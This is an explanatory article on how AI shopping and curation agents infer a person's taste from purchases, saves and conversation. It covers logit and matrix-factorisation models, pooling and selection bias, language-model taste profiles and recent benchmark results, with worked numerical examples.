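# Learning a user's taste for AI shopping and curation agents, compared with engagement-optimised recommendation

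## Shopping agents, curation agents and preference models

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for products, compares them and sometimes buys them on a person's behalf. A curation agent selects articles, films, music or posts for one person. Both need a model of that person's taste, which they usually have to infer from past choices because hardly anyone writes their taste down.

Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to buy a winter coat for under $300. Hundreds of coats sold online meet both conditions, and the agent has to rank them using the request and the person's last two years of purchases. These include three grey jumpers, a pair of walking boots, a child's ski jacket, and a bright yellow raincoat that the person returned after four days. They don't include a winter coat, because the person last bought one five years ago. The person might like grey, or grey jumpers might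 have been on sale that week. The ski jacket was a present. The order history doesn't show whether the person returned the raincoat because of its colour or because the sleeves were too short.

A shopping or curation agent ranks options for a person using a preference model, which is a mathematical or written representation of what that person likes. A written preference model is called a taste profile. An example might be "prefers muted colours, buys mid-priced outdoor brands, avoids paying for delivery". A language model can read this profile before choosing.

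A mathematical preference model gives each option a utility, a number that represents how good the option is for the person. If u(x) is the utility of coat x, the agent ranks coat a above coat b whenever u(a) > u(b), and buys the coat with the highest utility. Only the order of the utilities matters for a single pick, but their sizes also matter when the agent has to weigh a gamble, such as a coat that will be either ideal or unwearable depending on how it fits.

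The definition doesn't specify what "good" means. The number could be the chance that the person presses "buy" today, the rating they would give the coat in March, or the verdict they would reach after a week's thought. This matters because a coat at 70% off, with a countdown clock beside the price, might come first by one of these standards and last by another.

Much of the work on taste starts from revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. In the coat errand, the $300 limit is a stated preference, and the grey jumpers count as a revealed one if the assumption holds. The two can conflict. If the person has named a budget for each of their last four large purchases and gone over it every time, the agent has to decide how seriously to take the limit.

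Engagement is measured use of a service, such as clicks, likes, viewing time and session length. An engagement-optimised recommender, which many social media feeds use, ranks items by predicted engagement. Like a shopping agent, it has a model of each user, often a detailed one, and both can draw on the same history. If they differ, it is in what their ranking scores represent.

### The evidence an agent may hold

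None of the usual kinds of evidence is a direct reading of taste, and each falls short in its own way.

- A purchase shows that the person paid this price on this day, given the options in view. It does not show who the item was for, whether it pleased anyone, or what the person would have picked from a wider range.
- A return shows that something went wrong, though without a reason attached it cannot separate a bad fit from a change of heart. Nor does keeping an item prove much, since plenty of people never get round to the post office.
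- Ratings and reviews carry a judgement made after use, often with the reason for it. People review only some of what they buy, however, and a one-star review may be about the courier.
- Saved lists show interest without commitment, so a $2,000 coat on a wish list may be a plan or a daydream.
- A playlist is a deliberate choice, usually made for an occasion. One made for running is weak evidence about music for dinner.
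- A skip shows that the listener did not want this song at this moment, and leaves open whether they dislike it or have heard it twice already that morning.
- Viewing time measures attention finely and in bulk. It cannot tell enjoyment from irritation, or either from a viewer who has fallen asleep.
- Conversation can supply plans and reasons that no order history contains, such as a move to Norway in January. But people misremember, leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and sometimes describe the person they would like to be.

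The most plentiful evidence of a person's taste tends to be the kind they produce without effort. An evening of short videos can produce hundreds of recorded viewing times, while the same person might write two reviews a year. A system that learns from whatever data is most plentiful will therefore learn largely from the moments when its user was thinking least carefully.

The data an agent has about a user also depends on who runs it. A shop's assistant can start from the user's purchases in that shop, while a personal agent can draw on several services if the user allows it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes it turning a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and acting on details the person mentioned only once. Saved posts and conversations thus become evidence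 for purchases, but the grocery list is less useful if the person saved the video because it was funny and didn't mean to cook the dish.

### From evidence to action

An agent's work has four steps: gathering evidence, inferring taste, ranking options and acting. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that gives a concrete version of the first three. It defines the task as L = A(q, X; W), where q is the shopper's request, X is a written account of the shopper's preferences and constraints, and W is the open web. The agent A explores W and returns L, a list of products.

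The researchers took purchase histories and reviews from Amazon customers who had each written at least 100 reviews. For each customer, they kept only the purchases and reviews for the type of product that person bought most often. They gave these to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, which wrote a taste profile, X. The agents under test then had to find suitable products.

Some shoppers named a particular item, some gave only a type of product, and some made no request and left the agent to propose things they might like. The winter coat belongs to the second group, where Kim and colleagues use clothing as their example of a choice that depends heavily on subjective style.

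To score the lists, the team had GPT-5-mini write a checklist for each shopper, covering brands, price, reliance on reviews, required functions, looks, and expectations about sellers and shipping. A language model then checked the products against it, using information from the product pages. The team judged current agents "largely insufficient". Results varied considerably between types of product, particularly where the choice depended on looks. The agents also struggled to take account of price and reviews, partly because they handled web pages with changing content badly.

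The set-up is easier for the agents than the coat errand would be. A history full of headphones provides plenty of evidence about the shopper's taste in headphones, whereas the coat buyer's history contains no winter coat, and the buyer returned the raincoat in it. The checklist also comes from the profile that the language model wrote, so a high score means that the products fit that profile, which the shopper might not consider accurate.

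Mistakes early in this sequence carry through to later steps. If the agent wrongly infers that a person loves grey, even a flawless ranking will select the best grey coat under $300. Buying the coat can then reinforce the mistake. The purchase enters the person's history, and the agent may later treat it as further evidence that they like grey, even though they only approved the option on the screen.

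Shopping and curation agents differ most in the last step, when they act. A curation agent plays a song or moves an article to the top of a list, and a bad guess wastes a few minutes. A shopping agent spends money, and after a bad guess somebody has to return the item.

### What the agents can do in late 2026, and who uses them

Agents that complete purchases for ordinary consumers are very new. Meta launched one, Muse, on September 8. Chatbots answer questions and retrieve information, while agents can also act for the user, according to the Associated Press report *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, who at launch had to be an adult in the United States. According to Meta, it checks with the user before it buys anything, and it can pay with a single-use card number from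 Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Users can also tell it to forget particular things it has learned about them. Two weeks after the launch, CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported that it ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's rival agents, called dots, gained the ability to pay on November 13, 2026, through a service offered first to Pro subscribers in the US. Every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). On December 2, OpenAI extended dots themselves to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide.

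OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "learn what matters to you", but its examples require very different amounts of this learning. In one, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The dot has to remember the purchase but needs almost no knowledge of the user's taste, since practically everyone would like the $300. Watching for apartments that suit the user's budget and preferences requires much more knowledge of taste.

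Amazon and Walmart run their own shopping assistants, and in August Home Depot extended its assistant, Magic Apron, to all of its stores. Target's customers can describe an occasion to ChatGPT, get product ideas and buy the products in a single checkout. Some retailers, including Amazon, block outside agents such as Muse.

No curation agent has had a comparable launch. Services that carry music, video and posts still do most of the selection through their own recommenders. The closest thing to a curation agent that many people have encountered is a feature such as Spotify's AI playlists, where a listener describes a mood or an occasion and the software chooses songs to match, guided by the person's listening history.

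How much people use shopping agents depends heavily on what counts as use. Before the Thanksgiving weekend, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, according to a National Retail Federation figure in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026). *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% would trust it with the transaction. It also cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants account for under 1% of retailers' web traffic.

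Actual orders are even rarer. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2025, according to the New York Times. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same days, which puts ag orders at about one dollar in 2,000. The figure covers only payments made through Stripe, but Muse can pay through Stripe's wallet, and an enormous volume elsewhere seems unlikely.

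These numbers are compatible. In Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), the commerce analyst Andrew Lipsman says most consumers use AI to discover products and track deals, then press "buy" themselves. Of the four steps, they hand some of the ranking to AI but take the action themselves. Growth is fast from this low base. Marketplace also reports early figures from the software company Adobe showing that visits to retail sites from AI services on Thanksgiving Day were up more than 150% on the year before.

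The agents' work is also uneven. In the autumn, the card company Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many of the agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or did not ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. A smoother checkout would not fix these errors, because they come from gathering too little evidence about the shopper's taste or inferring it wrongly.

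Visa at least checked the results against what the shopper needed. Most of the other figures count visits, orders and dollars. Walmart, for instance, reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than the average customer. These users may have found better things, they may have bought more than they would have liked, or big spenders may simply be the people who try the assistant. The 35% would be the same in each case. The coat buyer's agent faces the same difficulty. It could become very good at predicting which coat this person would click on late in the evening, with the sale clock running, and still buy one that goes unworn, because it has learned what the person will do rather than what the person wants.

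## Inferring taste from past choices

Even predicting what a person will choose is hard, because people don't choose consistently. Someone may buy a plain shirt in May and pass over the same shirt, at the same price, in June. The random utility model allows for this by treating an option's utility as the sum of a part calculated from attributes such as colour and price, and a random part. The random part, called noise, covers whatever the model leaves out, such as the cut of the collar or the shopper's mood.

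The standard version is the logit model, from McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). If U_A and U_B are the parts of the two utilities that come from attributes, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

Suppose a shopper's utility for a shirt is 1.2 if it is plain and 0 if it is patterned, minus 0.05 for every pound it costs. A plain shirt at £40 scores 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, and a patterned one at £30 scores −1.5. The difference is 0.7, so the formula gives a 67% chance that the shopper buys the plain shirt. Only the difference enters the formula, so the negative scores don't mean that the shopper dislikes both shirts. The weights are easier to interpret as a sum of money. Dividing the weight for plainness by the weight for price gives 1.2 / 0.05 = 24, so the shopper would pay £24 extra for a plain shirt, and would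 be equally likely to buy either shirt if the plain one cost £24 more.

With more than two options, the chance of choosing each one is its exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all the options. This formula, the logit, can go wrong when options resemble each other. If the shop adds a second plain shirt at £40, in a slightly different blue, it would probably take sales mostly from the first plain shirt. Under the logit formula, it takes the same proportion from both existing shirts, so the patterned shirt's chance falls from 33% to 20%. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called this property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without it. An agent searching online shops will often meet this problem because near-duplicates are common there.

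The opening of the BART railway in the San Francisco area gave McFadden's team an unusually clean test of the logit model. Beforehand, the team surveyed travellers, modelled how they chose between existing means of transport, and forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the true figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how much they would use buses. Errors in a model's weights can cancel out in a total for a whole city, but they have less room to do so when a shopping agent buys for one person.

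### Fitting the weights

An agent has to work out the weights 1.2 and 0.05 from a record of choices. It uses maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the record most probable. Suppose the shopper has chosen between many pairs of shirts, and bought the plain one 67% of the time when it cost £10 more than the patterned one and 43% of the time when it cost £30 more. The logarithm of the odds (the chance of buying plain divided by the chance of buying patterned) equals the difference in utility, which is 0.7 in the first case and −0.3 in the second. The extra £20 therefore lowers the difference by 1.0, or 0.05 per pound. The £10 gap in the first case lowers it by 0.5, so the weight on plainness is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

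This works only because the price gap varied. If plain shirts had always cost £10 more, a shopper with weights of 1.2 for plainness and 0.05 for price would be indistinguishable from one with a weight of 0.7 for plainness and no interest in price.

AI developers use the same two-option formula, which they call the Bradley–Terry model, to fine-tune language models on human feedback, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes.

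Noisier choices shrink every fitted weight. *logitr* (2022), which describes software for such models, explains that the formula has no separate term for the amount of noise, so each fitted weight is the person's underlying weight divided by the scale of the noise. If the shopper starts choosing in a hurry and the noise doubles, the fitted weights halve to 0.6 and 0.025. The difference between the two shirts falls to 0.35, and the chance of buying the plain one drops from 67% to 59%. Bierlaire's teaching note *Choice with multiple alternatives* shows that every option becomes equally likely as the noise grows without limit.

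The £24 doesn't change, because both weights shrink by the same factor. But the agent can't distinguish a careless shopper with strong tastes from a careful shopper with weak ones. Multiplying the weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, according to *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026), so more choices of the same kind won't help. This matters when the agent decides how much to search, because the careless shopper would be glad if it searched another ten shops for the right plain shirt, while the careful one would hardly notice the difference.

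### Borrowing from other people

Few people have bought enough shirts for an agent to infer their taste reliably from those purchases alone. Suppose someone has bought three shirts, each time choosing a plain one over a patterned one at the same price. Maximum likelihood gives no finite weight for plainness, because a larger weight always makes those choices more probable. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) tested several methods by predicting people's later choices from their first few. Models fitted to one person's choices alone did poorly when those choices were few.

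The usual remedy is to pull each person's estimate towards a group average. For a single weight, the formula is

estimate = (1 − B) × own estimate + B × group average

where B lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the person makes more choices. If the shopper's own record suggests 2.0 for plainness, the group average is 0.4 and B is 0.5, the agent uses 1.2. After many more purchases B might be 0.1, and the agent would use 1.84 if the record still suggested 2.0. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the version for many weights at once. It comes from hierarchical Bayes, the dominant method in marketing research, which estimates the group's average and spread together with each person's weights. The formula is exact for a simpler model with bell-shaped noise and approximate for the logit.

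Pooling works best for typical shoppers. It pulls the estimate for someone with unusual taste towards an average that doesn't describe them, so an agent that relies on it will keep suggesting popular shirts until that person has bought enough unpopular ones. Liu and Zhang looked for a way round this using records of yogurt purchases. They compared hierarchical Bayes with TabPFN, a general-purpose prediction model trained on synthetic tables, which doesn't assume that tastes follow a bell curve. With the data reorganised to suit it, TabPFN predicted new purchases better and ran 16 times faster. Its lead was largest for people with 10 to 40 recorded purchases, where pooling most distorts the estimates for atypical people. Identifying the buyer of each purchase improved TabPFN's predictions more than any change in how the data represented the competing yogurts.

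A new service may have no data from other customers to pool. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tried using a language model's general knowledge instead. For example, they gave the model a Swiss rail traveller's details, such as age, income and the purpose of the trip, and asked how many francs the traveller would pay to save an hour. Software converted the answers into starting weights, then updated them with the traveller's own choices. Before the agent had seen any of a person's choices, this method predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points better than a blank start across seven datasets, on subjects from commuting to beer.

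Data from real people usually did better still. On a set of London journeys, a hierarchical model fitted to other travellers got 78% of first predictions right, against 62% for the language model's guess. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the guess helped about as much as surveying 6 to 40 people. On three of the seven datasets, the guess was no more accurate than starting without one after a single observed choice. Leaving out the personal details made little difference on most of the datasets, so the language model mainly contributed knowledge of how people in general trade time against money, and much less about the particular traveller.

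### Learning the attributes too

To use a logit model, someone has to list the attributes that matter, which is feasible for shirts but much harder for songs or films. Collaborative filtering works without such a list, predicting what one person will like from patterns in what many people have chosen or rated. For instance, it can find viewers who liked the same three films as Joe and recommend a fourth that they all enjoyed.

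Matrix factorisation is the best-known form. It gives each user u a list of numbers, p_u, and each item i a list of the same length, q_i. The predicted liking is the dot product of the two lists:

r_ui = q_i · p_u = q_i1 × p_u1 + q_i2 × p_u2 + …

With two factors, a shopper at (0.9, −0.4) and a shirt at (1.0, 0.5) give (0.9 × 1.0) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = 0.7. Real systems use perhaps 20 to 100 factors, according to *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009) by Koren, Bell and Volinsky, who were among the winners of Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations. Nobody specifies what the factors mean. The software adjusts the numbers to reduce its squared errors on known ratings plus a penalty on large numbers. The penalty stops it from fitting accidents in the data. In the Netflix ratings, one factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with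 strong female leads. *Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that factors often have no such obvious meaning.

Part of a rating reflects the film's general popularity and the user's general harshness, rather than the match between them. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe is a harsh critic who gives 0.3 less. His predicted rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars before the dot product adds anything about his taste. For a user with very few ratings, the penalty keeps p_u close to zero, so the prediction depends mostly on the film's general popularity, which is another form of pooling.

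*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), which tested recommendations based on written profiles of users, found that matrix factorisation was still the best of the older methods at predicting ratings. The method's main weakness for a shopping agent is that it has no useful q_i for a product nobody has bought or rated, and the open web is full of such products. The shirt model, by contrast, can score a new shirt as soon as the agent knows its price and whether it is plain.

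### Learning from one shopper or from many

Ariely, Lynch and Aparicio (2004), in *Learning by Collaborative and Individual-Based Recommendation Agents*, used simulations to compare agents that learn from one person with agents that learn from a crowd. They created a catalogue of 1,000 products, each scored on three attributes, and 180 shoppers who had already accepted or rejected every product. Each of 200 new shoppers then received 100 recommendations in a row. Each time, the agent drew 20 products from the catalogue, recommended one, and learned only whether the shopper bought it.

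One agent fitted a logit model to the new shopper's decisions, without using data from the 180 earlier shoppers. Another relied on the earlier shoppers whose records were most similar to the new shopper's. A third sorted all the shoppers into nine clusters and recommended whatever the new shopper's cluster bought most. Random recommendations succeeded 20% of the time.

| Agent learned from | Long-run success rate | Long-run rate with noisier purchases |
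|---|---|---|
| The shopper's own decisions | 80% | 71% |
| The most similar shoppers | 58% | 39% |
| The shopper's cluster | 50% | 40% |

The agent that learned from one person started worst but overtook the others after about 20 recommendations. It also adapted best when the researchers permanently changed the shoppers' tastes after 20 rounds.

The clustering agent did badly partly because of its early guesses. It put each new shopper into a cluster at random, so only about 11% should have stayed where they began, but almost 30% did. The agent kept recommending the favourites of the cluster it had guessed, and the shopper's reactions to those products gave it little evidence about which other cluster would fit better. Any agent that offers only what it already expects the person to like risks the same problem. The agent that fitted a logit model avoided it fairly well, because each purchase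 or refusal changed its weights directly.

The figure of 20 recommendations depends on the set-up. The individual agent could see exactly the three attributes that mattered to the shoppers, and Ariely and colleagues note that it might never have caught up if enough important attributes had been missing. The collaborative agents had an unrealistic advantage too, as no real shop has every customer's verdict on every product. The order in which the methods succeed seems more likely to hold elsewhere, and it suggests starting with collaborative recommendations and shifting to an individual model as evidence builds up. Ariely and colleagues were cautious even about this approach, because an agent's early recommendations determine what it can learn from, and collaborative ones may not produce the evidence that an individual model needs.

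### Several tastes in one person

The models so far give each person one set of weights. Such a model will represent someone who wears plain shirts to work and patterned ones on holiday as not caring about pattern.

In *Capturing Heterogeneity Among Consumers with Multi-taste Preferences*, Liu and Dzyabura (2017) give each person several sets of weights and score an option by whichever set rates it highest. A loud shirt then needs to score well only on the holiday weights. They tested this on AllRecipes, where users save recipes to a "recipe box". They used 1,000 popular main-dish and meat recipes and 1,000 users who had saved at least 100 of them, and described each recipe by 84 ingredients and cooking methods.

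The model did best with four tastes, which the researchers labelled high-effort cooking, Italian and pasta, chicken and healthy, and traditional American. The average user had 2.4 of them. Butter had a weight of +6.2 in high-effort cooking and between −4.6 and −10.5 in the other three. A model with one taste per person gave butter a weight of −0.01, which would suggest indifference to it.

The butter result is less impressive than it first appears, because the model seems to have largely sorted recipes by whether they contain butter. The high-effort taste starts from a baseline of −8.3, so a recipe without butter scores badly on it almost regardless of what else it contains, while a recipe with butter scores badly on the other three tastes.

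The four-taste model also predicted poorly. It correctly identified 134 of the roughly 23,500 saved recipes held back for testing, while the single-taste model identified 2. Both were right about 88% of the time overall, but so was a rule that always predicts a recipe won't be saved. The four-taste model did slightly worse than the single-taste one when judged by the probabilities they gave to the held-back data. It is still plausible that people have several tastes, but a list of ingredients gives little information about which chicken dish someone will save. The test also counted every unsaved recipe as rejected, even though users had probably never seen many of them.

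### What choice data leave out

To fit a choice model, an agent needs to know what the person turned down as well as what they bought. Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* explains that the usual method assumes the person considered every option on the list. Matrix factorisation has a related difficulty because its training commonly includes user-item pairs with no recorded preference. If the software scores those pairs as zero, a shirt that someone never saw lowers the estimate of how much they like similar shirts.

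Suppose the plain shirt is out of stock in the shopper's size on half of their visits, and they buy the patterned one instead. They choose plain 67% of the time when it is available, but plain shirts make up only 33% of their order history. An agent that knows the price weight of 0.05 and assumes both shirts were always available will estimate the weight for plainness as −0.19 instead of 1.2. It will therefore infer that the shopper would pay nearly £4 to avoid a plain shirt, when they would actually pay £24 extra to get one.

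The agent can correct for this by comparing each purchase only with what was available at the time. In this example, ignoring the visits when the plain shirt was sold out brings the weight back to 1.2. But the agent needs stock records, which the shop may not share. People also don't notice everything that is available. Lecture slides from the EPFL Transport and Mobility Laboratory, on how travellers choose between means of transport, include the question of how to model "awareness" of a bus service, but then use a fixed rule for which options count.

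Position on the page can bias the same weight upwards. If the shop always lists the plain shirt first, and first place adds 0.5 to a shirt's utility, the agent will estimate the weight on plainness as 1.7 instead of 1.2. The agent can treat position as another attribute, but this helps only if the order sometimes changed. A shop can measure the effect of position by occasionally shuffling its listings, though some customers will then see a worse page. A shopping agent could also shuffle the options it shows its own user.

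The agent also has to account for price. A shopper might pay £10 more for a plain shirt than for a patterned one, but not £30 more. An agent that ignores price would conclude that they like plain shirts in the first case and dislike them in the second. An order history usually contains the price of the shirt the person bought, but the model also needs the price of the one they didn't choose.

When a shop shows some items much more often than others, analysts can divide each response by the probability that the item was on display. If a green shirt appeared on one visit in ten, each response to it counts ten times. A few odd responses to rarely shown items can therefore dominate the estimate, and the method can't help with items the shop never showed.

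Labour economists have long faced a similar problem, because people take jobs only when their market wage exceeds the least they would accept. A Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on James Heckman's work explains that estimates will be biased unless the method accounts for the fact that workers are not a random sample. An order history isn't a random sample of a person's reactions to shirts either, because it contains only the shirts they thought worth buying, from the shops they happened to visit.

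Gifts and purchases on shared accounts may reflect somebody else's taste. Koren and colleagues mention that the person rating films in a household can change over time, and that heavy advertising can distort ratings. They suggest giving each observation a confidence weight, so that a one-off event counts for less than a repeated one. That would discount the child's ski jacket in the coat buyer's history. But it would give more weight to nappies bought every fortnight for a baby, which are poor evidence of the buyer's taste. Modelling several tastes per account doesn't solve the problem, because a couple sharing an account can leave the same record as one person who dresses in two styles. A gift label or a second delivery address helps when available.

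### Saves, playlists and deletions as evidence

Saving one item doesn't prevent a person from saving another. Liu and Dzyabura could therefore find 1,000 users in a single sample who had each saved at least 100 recipes, far more choices than most people make when buying shirts. But saves reveal little about what a person would give up. If the shopper saves 30 shirts priced between £20 and £200, and 25 of them are plain, the agent learns a good deal about the shopper's taste in pattern but very little about the £24.

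An agent could learn about style from saves and about price from purchases, but it can't compare the fitted weights directly, because the weights from each source are divided by that source's own noise. If people save things more casually than they buy them, a weight of 0.6 from saves may reflect the same strength of taste as a weight of 1.2 from purchases. To put the two sets of weights on a common scale, the agent needs at least one attribute that affects both kinds of choice in the same way.

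Deleting a song from a playlist does not necessarily mean that the user dislikes it. They have almost certainly heard the song, which avoids the problem of options never shown. However, they must have liked it enough to add it, and they may still prefer it to most of the songs they never added. An agent that treats every deletion as a strong dislike could end up avoiding the kind of music its user likes best.

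Repeated use is better evidence of taste than a single save. Koren and colleagues argue that a recurring event is more likely to reflect a person's opinion. A curation agent can observe a listener returning to the same album dozens of times in a month, but a shopping agent seldom observes such repetition outside groceries and household goods.

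## Taste profiles kept by language models, and how well they predict purchases

A language model can use a person's history without fitting any weights to it. If the person who returned the yellow raincoat left a note about short sleeves, the model can read the note and look for a coat with longer ones. It can also judge a product that nobody has rated, which matrix factorisation can't do. In the tests so far, language models have been very good at finding products that fit a request, but much worse at predicting which of them a particular person will buy.

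In a shopping agent built on a language model, gathering evidence, inferring taste and ranking options usually break down into five steps:

1. It stores the person's history.
2. It selects the records that bear on the request, or reads a taste profile written earlier.
3. It infers the need behind the request. "Something warm for work" could mean a coat, a fleece or a heater.
4. It retrieves candidates with a search engine.
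5. It compares the candidates and picks one, or ranks several.

The search step limits how much knowing a shopper's taste can help. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMRERANK*, used four search engines to look for particular products in a large Amazon catalogue. On average, the right product appeared among the first 100 results only 32% of the time. In the other cases the language model never received it, so even a perfect description of the shopper would not have helped.

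### Raw history, retrieved records or a short profile

The simplest way to use a user's history is to paste it into the language model's prompt. This leaves nothing out, but the history may contain only a few relevant purchases among hundreds of irrelevant ones, and the model has to process them all again for every request.

Retrieval keeps the prompt short by fetching only the records that resemble the request, so it can miss relevant records that don't. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that serve the same user over many tasks, describes one user whose food preferences changed. A search for "spicy Sichuan" retrieved an old record that no longer applied, and a request involving scissors retrieved no food preferences. An agent that kept a summary written by a language model did better across this user's 20 tasks, but this result covers only one user.

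A taste profile, the third option, is short and reusable, and the person can read it, but whoever writes it has to decide what to leave out. Kim and colleagues compared the options by giving GPT-5-mini two products from the same person's history, one the person had rated highly and one they had rated poorly, and asking which suited the person better. The model was right 54% of the time with a search request alone, 70% with the raw purchase history, 78% with a written profile and 81% with a checklist version of the profile.

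The profile's lead may be partly an artefact, because the profiles drew on the person's reviews, possibly including those of the two products being compared. The test also covered only 250 comparisons. Still, people give reasons in their reviews, and a profile can include those reasons explicitly.

### Training a model to write profiles

A language model's summary of someone's purchases won't necessarily help anyone choose, so Peng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write profiles that improve another model's choices.

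The small model reads the titles and descriptions of a person's past purchases. It is instructed to list three to six preferences about one type of product, each in at most 20 words and with a short quotation from the purchase records as evidence, and to leave out any preference with weak evidence.

During training, it writes eight profiles for the same history. A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then reads each profile together with a request and five products, one of which is the right answer, and picks a product. It does this five times per profile. If it picks the right product four times, the profile scores 0.8. The full reward is

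reward = share of correct picks + 0.4 × quality score

where the quality score comes from simple automatic checks, for example on length and repetition. Training makes the small model more likely to write profiles like the ones that scored best for that history. Nobody has to write a model answer, and because the profile doesn't depend on the request, an agent can write it once and use it for later searches.

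The requests came from five-star Amazon reviews, which the researchers reduced to an item and a use, such as "a laptop for gaming". The reviewed product counted as the right answer. For the final test, o4-mini ranked the 100 search results. A ranking scored 1 if the right product came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if it came below tenth. The table gives the average score multiplied by 100.

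| What o4-mini read about the shopper | Electronics | Beauty and personal care | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.08 | 4.33 | 6.71 |
| Raw purchase history | 10.05 | 4.25 | 7.15 |
| Profile by GPT-5.5 | 9.91 | 4.03 | 6.97 |
| Profile by the small model, untrained | 9.78 | 4.07 | 6.93 |
| Profile by the small model, trained | 11.25 | 4.75 | 8.00 |

GPT-5.5's profiles helped less than the small trained model's, and less than the raw history, even though GPT-5.5 is far more capable. For beauty products, o4-mini predicted slightly worse with the history or the untrained models' profiles than with no information about the shopper. Profiles that also covered purchases in other categories improved predictions for electronics but worsened them for beauty products, perhaps because brand and budget preferences carry over from one gadget to another but are little help in predicting which face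 cream someone will buy.

These differences are small. The closest rival, MR.Rec, which writes much longer profiles, averaged 7.41. Judging from the percentages reported for the search step, there were only about 143 test requests for electronics and 114 for beauty products. In electronics, the trained profile's lead over MR.Rec is about equal to the gain from moving one product out of 143 from outside the top ten to first place. The evidence that a short profile can do as well as a much longer text is therefore stronger than the evidence that this training method improves choices.

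Another limitation is that a profile can earn the reward by leading o4-mini to the right product, even if the profile describes the shopper incorrectly.

### Matching a request and knowing a taste

A shopping agent can seem to know a user's taste when it has only understood the request. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated these two abilities using 5,648 real shopping sessions from a short-video and livestream platform that also sells products.

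The team kept sessions in which someone searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within 30 minutes of the first search. The person also must have viewed at least nine other products in the same category as the purchase. The team took a vague query and a specific query from each session. The vague query was the first one related to the purchase, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day). The specific query was the last clear description before the purchase, such as "oversized long-sleeve".

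Each user's history covered up to 60 days before the session and contained 187 records on average, including 18 orders. A language model received a query, up to 60 of these records and a set of products, and had to rank the product the person later bought as high as possible. Yang and colleagues compared the language models with UniSAR, a recommender trained on users' past searches and purchases. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and UniSAR ranked the purchased product first.

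| Alternatives | Query | History | GPT-5.2 | UniSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random products | Vague | Yes | 95.9% | 81.3% |
| Products the person also viewed | Vague | No | 23.8% | 14.1% |
| Products the person also viewed | Vague | Yes | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| Products the person also viewed | Specific | No | 33.4% | 18.3% |
| Products the person also viewed | Specific | Yes | 37.4% | 29.2% |

Random alternatives make the task easy. If someone searches for face cream and most of the alternatives are toys, trousers and kettles, a model can pick the right product from the query alone, without knowing the person's taste. The task is harder when the alternatives are products the person also viewed, because most of them fit the query. These sets contained 14 products on average, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored much higher than that even without the person's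 history, and adding the history raised its score by only 1.8 percentage points.

UniSAR gained 11.8 points from history. It had been trained on how past behaviour relates to later purchases, whereas GPT-5.2 had to infer this from the prompt. But UniSAR started from a much lower base, and history only brought it level with GPT-5.2 on this measure. It placed the purchase among its first five products 59.2% of the time, against 78.3% for GPT-5.2. The result suggests that the histories contain evidence GPT-5.2 fails to use, but it doesn't show that the older kind of recommender is better at predicting what people buy.

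A second test supports this. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the product a person bought and one of the products they rejected, and asked which the person had bought. It was right 70.8% of the time from the query alone, 83.1% with the person's history, and 68.1% with a history of the same length from a different user. The gain therefore came from information about the particular person, not from the extra text.

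History helped a lot with pairs but little with full rankings. One reason is that a product that wins 83% of its pairings against 13 rivals still loses to about two of them, so it would typically come third. GPT-5.2 could also read full product details in the pairs test, including materials and ingredients, while the ranking prompt gave it only titles and prices. When it had only price, promotion and delivery terms, its accuracy with pairs fell to 58.2%. But the missing details don't fully explain the difference, because an agent version of GPT-5.2 that could look them up ranked the purchase first only 26.2% of the time with vague queries.

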